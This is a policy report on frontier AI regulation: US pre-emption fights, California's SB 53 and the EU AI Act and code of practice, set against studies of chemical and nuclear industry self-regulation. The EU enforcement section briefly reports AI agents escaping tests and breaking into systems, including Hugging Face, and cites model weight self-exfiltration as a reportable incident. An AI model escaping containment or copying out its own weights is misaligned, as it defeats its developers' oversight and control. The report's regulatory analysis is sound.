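The main argument for pre-emption is that AI companies operate nationally, so fifty sets of rules would waste time and money. The burden of incident reporting looks manageable so far, because a company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Conflicting definitions and audit rules could be more expensive, especially if many more states pass laws.

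States reply that Congress has left them to act alone. When he signed SB 53, Newsom pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework and offered the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote a letter opposing a proposal to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill. They argued that states needed to be free to use their existing laws against AI risks and to write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

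In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration has to persuade judges to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

The effect of a federal law on California's rules would depend largely on whether it set a minimum or a maximum standard. If Congress set a minimum standard that gave companies 30 days to report an incident, California could keep its 15-day deadline. If that standard were also a maximum, companies in California would have twice as long to report as they do now, and the state could lose its power to enforce the rule.

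The FRONTIER Act shares many of the accord's principles. Both it and the House proposal for accredited security audits could give the whole country stronger rules than SB 53. Either could also weaken oversight if it displaced the state laws and left enforcement to a federal agency with little money or interest. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills, so any deal on pre-emption will probably need support from both parties.

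## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can test a model itself and order it off the market, which California cannot do under SB 53.

The arrangement is a clear case of co-regulation, which here works in five steps:

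1. EU lawmakers passed the Act, which took effect in August 2024. It states the duties in general terms, such as to assess and reduce certain risks.
2. Independent experts turned those duties into specific measures.
3. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives confirmed that the resulting code was adequate.
4. Each company follows the code or demonstrates that it meets the duties some other way.
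5. The Commission's AI Office checks.

The law's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, lets companies rely on a code of practice only until a "harmonised standard", a formal European technical standard, replaces it.

### Which models have which duties

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. They make exceptions for narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech.

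According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that offers such a model in the EU must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

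Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and the last one if nobody charges for them and they meet some other conditions.

The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Their developers must test the models (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

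The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the heavier European duties but would not be a frontier model under SB 53. The Act also lacks a revenue test like California's $500 million one, so it covers small developers with large models.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training begins. They can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. But the Commission won't accept the argument that good safeguards remove the systemic risk, because the Act requires those safeguards.

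The threshold can miss models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Under the guidelines, a developer does not have to count the computing that went into the stronger model. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 operations, then uses it to make a smaller model with another 4 × 10^24. The smaller model falls below the threshold, so it is not presumed to have systemic risk, even if it is nearly as capable as its parent. The Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk.

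### What a company gains by signing

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to Portugal Global, the country's trade agency. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the work on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. That chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, while the other two, on transparency and copyright, are relevant to every provider of a general-purpose model.

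Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign, so the benefit of signing is mostly in how the Commission treats them.

| | Signs and follows the code | Does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Following the code | Other measures, which the company must explain, for instance by comparing them with the code's |
| Supervision | The Commission mainly checks that the company follows the code | The company may get more requests for information and for access to its models |
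| Fines | The Commission takes the company's commitments into account | No credit for following the code |

Signing the code does not give a company immunity, or even a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. Only a harmonised standard would create that presumption. The AI Office promised that for the first year, which ended in August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

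The code is optional, but less so than the Seoul commitments were. A company that refuses the code must give a regulator a written explanation, which was not required of companies that ignored the Seoul commitments.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

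These totals are a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers, because many of the signatories are small European firms that probably have no model with systemic risk. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index are a more useful group to count. Four signed in full (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) and xAI signed in part. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not sign.

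Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both called the code unworkable before the final version came out, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). Google signed the code anyway. Meta has since signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, so it does not object to all European codes.

No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. The Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU, including models that anyone can download. Enforcing it may be harder, because some have little business in Europe to lose and nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded.

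### What became stricter

The safety chapter and the duties behind it go further than companies' earlier promises in several places.

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but no official was responsible for reading them. The code's first safety commitment, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable. Signatories must also send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's instructions for providers. Mistral had no public framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in July, but it may have sent one to the AI Office. Each company still writes its own framework, so it has a large say in what counts as acceptable.

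Companies also have less freedom to choose which risks they address. OpenAI, for example, no longer covers persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, but in Europe it must address manipulation as a systemic risk, however it organises its own policy. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that developers must address, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

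The change is probably largest for incident reporting. Signatories of the 2023 White House pledge promised to share information about dangers, but only two of the sixteen had published evidence of sharing it with a government. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission interprets this to include serious security breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, even if nobody is hurt. In California, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury.

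### The Commission's powers and the size of a fine

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. (Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.) Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- request documents and information;
- evaluate a model and demand access to it;
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
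- impose fines.

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to offer access to their models, whereas a company that refuses today risks a fine. OpenAI had volunteered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement, although Britain's institute had already tested the model.

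The European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the penalty clause, which sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, which is 15 per cent of a year's sales for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The law also requires fines to be proportionate, so a small company would be unlikely to pay that much.

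A fine as large as the EU's could change the company's decision in the earlier example about paying for outside tests. With the same figures in euros, the tests cost €20 million, the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, and discovery would cost €100 million in lost business. If the company expected the full €1.5 billion fine, skipping the tests would have an expected loss of 0.10 × (€1,500 million + €100 million), or €160 million. Testing would save it money as long as it expected a fine of more than €100 million, a fifteenth of the maximum. California's fine of $1 million per violation barely affected the same calculation.

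However, the Commission has never fined a general-purpose model provider, so nobody knows what fine to expect. Before fining a company, it must establish that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear the company's side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions with companies the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

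### Enforcement in the first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions.

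The Commission did not name the companies that received requests, but Chinese companies were among them, according to the news site Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the summer's break-ins by their AI agents. Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing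 the replies.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. Investigating companies that came forward could make others less willing to do so. But if the Act required OpenAI and Anthropic to report these incidents, keeping quiet would also have been a breach.

### Does the Act cover models in testing?

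The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply to the tests. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so on a plain reading the Act did not cover it. The exclusion would be less help to a company testing a model already on the market.

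According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official offered a compromise in which the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. This position is awkward because the duty to prevent an escape would begin only once the model had escaped.

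The Commission's own guidelines give it a better argument. Under them, a model's life begins when its main training run starts, and the duty to assess and reduce risks continues throughout that life. A developer can also be required to notify the Commission before training, which would be odd if it had no safety duties until the model went on sale.

A company could argue that these duties cover a model's early stages only if the model eventually reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines don't settle this. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) noted that the Commission had promised to clarify what companies must do during development, but that the guidelines contained no significant explanation. The guidelines are also not binding, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

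The answer will also affect models that a company keeps for its own staff. According to the Commission, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company relies on heavily for its commercial products might qualify. One used purely for research probably would not, even if it were the company's most dangerous model.

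### The parts that the EU postponed

The general-purpose rules started on time, but the EU has delayed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. That ban has been in force since 2 December.

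In July 2025, more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. A Commission spokesperson replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." The EU eventually delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months but did not delay those for general-purpose models.

Siemens complained of "double regulation", because laws for particular industries already cover many products that contain AI. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, replied that moving everything into those laws would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Siemens's objection is reasonable for factory machines but much weaker for chatbots and the models behind them, which had no product safety law of their own for the Act to duplicate.

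### What changed, and what it cost

The summaries of training data are the best evidence that the Act changed what companies do. The duty to publish them began in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press later found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any in the required form. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, all three had. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models needed one, so about two-thirds of the expected summaries existed.

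The legal duty was the same in both years, and the main difference was that the Commission could issue fines in the second. The timing suggests that enforcement mattered more than the rule alone, though some companies may have needed time to prepare. This evidence is stronger than the White House study's because it includes an earlier observation of the same companies.

The summaries were poor, however. AIAL mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The Commission's template asks which web domains a company collected data from, but no company named the specific sites. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had already criticised the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures, so the companies fell short of a fairly lenient standard. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer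 AIAL found with a summary.

Evidence of safer models is harder to find. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a new document, but it does not show that the company tests or protects its models better. The replies to the August requests might show this, but the Commission hasn't published them.

The costs are also unclear. Companies have to maintain several sets of documents, and those with systemic-risk models also need testing and security, much of which the largest developers already paid for. No clear case seems to exist of a company delaying or withholding a frontier model in Europe because of these rules. Anthropic's limits on Mythos in the spring applied everywhere. The American export controls in June did more to keep a frontier model from Europeans than the AI Act has so far.

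### The industry's objections

The companies that asked for a delay in 2025 argued that the rules were unclear and threatened innovation, and that the code went beyond the law. They had good reason to complain about the timing, because the code came out only about three weeks before the duties began and the guidelines came out even later.

The Commission can partly answer the complaint about the code's scope by pointing out that signing is voluntary. But companies that refuse to sign must compare their own measures with the code or justify them in some other way, so it is a benchmark for them too. Still, two of the companies behind the letter, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, later signed the code, so they evidently preferred it to the alternative.

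President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal cases against Anthropic and OpenAI would add to that dispute. The Commission can reply that it has sent requests to Chinese companies too, and that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the break-ins themselves. This reply would be more persuasive if the Commission also acted against the Chinese developers that have published no training summaries.

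Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the Act gives the EU enough tools to deal with AI that escapes human control. She can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and she argues that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the case reaches court, Anthropic and OpenAI are most likely to challenge that argument.

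## What self-regulation did in older industries

There are very few comparisons between companies that joined an AI scheme and similar companies that did not. Many such comparisons exist for the American chemical industry, because factories have had to report toxic releases to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme.

### Responsible Care

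In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

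Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures rather than results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can jointly punish one of their own.

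### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Members made up about a tenth of the companies but owned roughly a third of the factories. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated normal releases for a factory of a given size and branch of the industry. They scored each factory on how far its releases were above or below that estimate, and measured improvement as the year-to-year change in a company's score.

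Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that members did not improve faster, but weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the same period, which would have looked like a great success without a comparison group. After 1990, non-members cut their releases faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit.

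The study could not fully solve the problem of self-selection. If companies that found pollution hard to cut were more likely to join, members would compare badly with non-members even if Responsible Care helped them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It looked for "instruments", factors that affect whether a company joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

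In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use Dow Chemical as an example. Local political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join Responsible Care, but it would not directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. The researchers can therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. The method fails if Dow copies cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, so they ran statistical checks for such copying.

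The study found that membership of the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure deserves some caution, because an earlier draft measured pollution per employee and found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the study nor the draft found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

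### Accidents may have fallen

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

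One programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas gradually reducing routine releases costs money and may go unnoticed. The industry had also created Responsible Care in response to an accident. This result matters for AI because most safety frameworks are meant to prevent accidents and attacks rather than continual minor harm. But the two estimates differ widely, which shows that the answer depends heavily on the method.

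### What outside certification changed

Critics of Responsible Care had long wanted outside checks, and the programme eventually added them. Its defenders said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, and that a new security programme included outside verification. Certification of the whole management system followed in 2005. Every member had to be audited by an independent, accredited firm by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

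The association imposed certification on all its members at once, which let researchers test its effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) ran a similar test on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

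Certification may have had a small effect that the research missed, but these results make it hard to argue that Responsible Care had lacked only an auditor. One likely reason certification did not help more is that auditors checked whether a company had a management system and was making progress, but did not require it to cut pollution to a set level. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, has the same limitation.

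Another reason may be that, by the time the auditors arrived, the law required non-members to do most of the same things as members. In a draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002.

Nearly 1,200 American Chemistry Council member facilities now undergo outside audits. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without a figure for non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme contributed to this reduction.

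### How a trend flattered the 33/50 programme

The EPA's 33/50 programme shows how misleading such a figure can be. In February 1991 the agency began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The national goals were cuts of 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, both from 1988 levels. Companies set their own targets and faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out.

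By 1992 releases had fallen 40 per cent, well beyond the first goal. The table breaks down the fall using figures from GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

| Part of the fall | Millions of pounds | Reduction over the period |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, 1988–1990, before the programme began | 238 | 16% |
| Participants, 1990–1992 | 246 | 34% |
| Non-participants, 1990–1992 | 112 | 22% |
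| Total, 1988–1992 | 596 | 40% |

Two-fifths of the fall came before the programme existed. Participants did cut releases faster than non-participants afterwards, but some of that reduction would probably have happened anyway. Participants cut 246 million pounds, or 34 per cent, which implies that they released about 724 million pounds in 1990. Had they cut 22 per cent, as non-participants did, the reduction would have been about 159 million pounds. The programme might therefore have caused the other 87 million pounds of the reduction, or 15 per cent of the fall that the EPA reported.

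Even this estimate could be wrong in either direction. The EPA believed the programme had also influenced some non-participants, which would make 87 million too low. But it could be too high because participants included most of the largest polluters, which may have had more cheap reductions available. The EPA had also chosen chemicals it was going to regulate under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, so companies had a good reason to start cutting early whether they joined or not.

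GAO noted that releases of untargeted chemicals had fallen 34 per cent between 1988 and 1992, which suggested that something other than the programme was responsible. A change in reporting rules weakens that comparison. In a companion report, also called *Toxic Substances* (1994), GAO explained that new instructions had let factories report ammonium sulphate, which was not one of the 17 targeted chemicals, as ammonia. This reduced total reported releases by about 400 million pounds.

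Economists still disagree about the programme. Innes and Sam (2008) note that an early study found significant reductions, but that Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect vanished once they accounted for changes over time. Their paper, *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007), concluded that the decline from 1991 to 1995 was a trend independent of the programme. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, and found that facilities that made their own commitment did not cut releases more than those that had not.

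However, McGuire, Hoang and Prakash's *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* found that 33/50 increased the use of pollution-reduction measures, and that some of this increase lasted after the programme ended. Adopting a measure does not necessarily reduce releases, but it is a benefit that a study of emissions over five years could miss.

### The wider evidence and ISO 14001

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies, published between 1999 and 2007, of voluntary environmental programmes. They counted only objectively measured changes, such as changes in pollution, recycling or time spent out of compliance with the law. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reported that the programmes had fallen short of expectations. Darnall said that some companies took credit for joining without adhering to the goals, and that non-participants may have set themselves stronger goals.

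Nine studies is a small sample, and much of the negative evidence from the United States comes from three programmes, including 33/50 and the early years of Responsible Care. A larger analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), covers 103 studies of 23 programmes and describes the research as inconclusive, partly because most studies look at one programme and so cannot compare designs.

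ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. A companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities also complied better with the Clean Air Act than they would have without certification. It took account of each facility's earlier compliance, so the result was not simply due to law-abiding companies seeking certification.

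Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001 but got no measurable benefit, although studies of ISO 14001 itself found one. Companies choose to seek an ISO 14001 certificate, often because customers want one, while Responsible Care's members had to accept audits to stay in their trade association. Managers who wanted the system may have used it better. The ISO studies may also not have fully corrected for self-selection.

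Certification has a mixed record in other fields too. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 relevant studies of eco-labels. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found a benefit.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs, even when the public never hears about it.

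The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs this system. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

Rees's evidence is a detailed history, not a comparison with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly every company in an industry joins at the same time, researchers cannot easily separate the programme's effect from everything else that changed. After Three Mile Island, for example, the commission also tightened its own rules. INPO probably helped, but nobody can quantify its contribution as economists did for Responsible Care.

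### Why companies join and why they shirk

King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry. The well-known companies had valuable reputations to protect. Heavier polluters had more to gain from looking like everyone else, and membership gave them what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". After an accident, they could also cite membership as evidence that they had not been negligent.

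Careless companies have the most reason to sign the White House Accord if judges give credit for signing without looking at what the company did. This is a drawback of treating the accord's controls as a standard of care, as the Cato Institute hopes courts will.

Free riding tempts good companies as well as bad ones. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* concludes that voluntary compliance by most companies may depend on forcing the rest to comply.

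The threat of law can make some companies act even when others do not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of companies cut pollution to keep a programme credible. Suppose ten companies face a law that would cost each of them $50 million, and legislators will drop it if at least six companies make a voluntary effort costing $20 million each. If five already have, the sixth saves $30 million by joining them, because its effort prevents the law. The seventh would gain nothing by joining, so the remaining four companies avoid the law without spending anything.

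This arrangement works only if legislators know how many companies have made the effort. If they count signatures instead, all ten can sign without making the effort and save the $20 million. If the threat of a law disappears, none of the ten has a financial reason to continue.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King concludes from his research that effective programmes rely on clear and impartial checks, and on pressure from non-profits or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The studies of Responsible Care's audits suggest that checks are not enough without that discipline.

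### How far the lessons apply to AI

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | The White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 companies | A few dozen electricity companies | Six companies |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong |
| Who checks | Each company | INPO staff and people from other plants | An auditor that the company chooses |
| Who sees a bad result | The trade association | Other chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
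| Who can order a shutdown | Nobody under the programme | The nuclear regulator | Nobody under the accord |
| Public data on harm | Toxic releases | Events reported to the regulator | No standard measure |

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and a disaster at one could hurt them all. In a group of six, each member can watch the others, and one company's refusal might be enough to bring on a law. But American electricity companies mostly did not compete for the same customers, so they lost little by sharing safety lessons. An AI company that slows down can lose business to its rivals within weeks. An American law would also not bind developers that operate only in China, so the threat of such a law gives them no reason to join.

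So far there is less evidence that the worst performers join AI schemes for cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which lead the AI Safety Index, have signed up to nearly all of them. xAI fits the pattern, since it signed the accord after failing the index, but Mistral and DeepSeek scored even lower and did not sign. Large, well-known companies are the most likely to join, as they were in the chemical industry. That could change if customers or courts start to reward membership.

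Any programme is hard to evaluate when severe harm is rare. The larger estimate for Responsible Care implies that, without the programme, plants would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year (2.99 ÷ 0.693). With nearly 3,000 plants, researchers had enough accidents to study. If nine AI companies had serious accidents at the same rate, there would be about two in five years. A programme that prevented 69 per cent of them would reduce the expected number to 0.6, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

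Counting less serious incidents would help only if companies reported them in the same way. The chemical industry's figures exist because Congress made reporting compulsory in 1986, so even the studies of voluntary programmes depended on a law. Even compulsory figures can improve just because a definition changed, as the ammonium sulphate case shows. AI companies now send some incident reports to California and the EU, but the public sees few of them. Until regulators publish comparable figures for companies inside and outside a scheme, researchers cannot repeat King and Lenox's study for AI.
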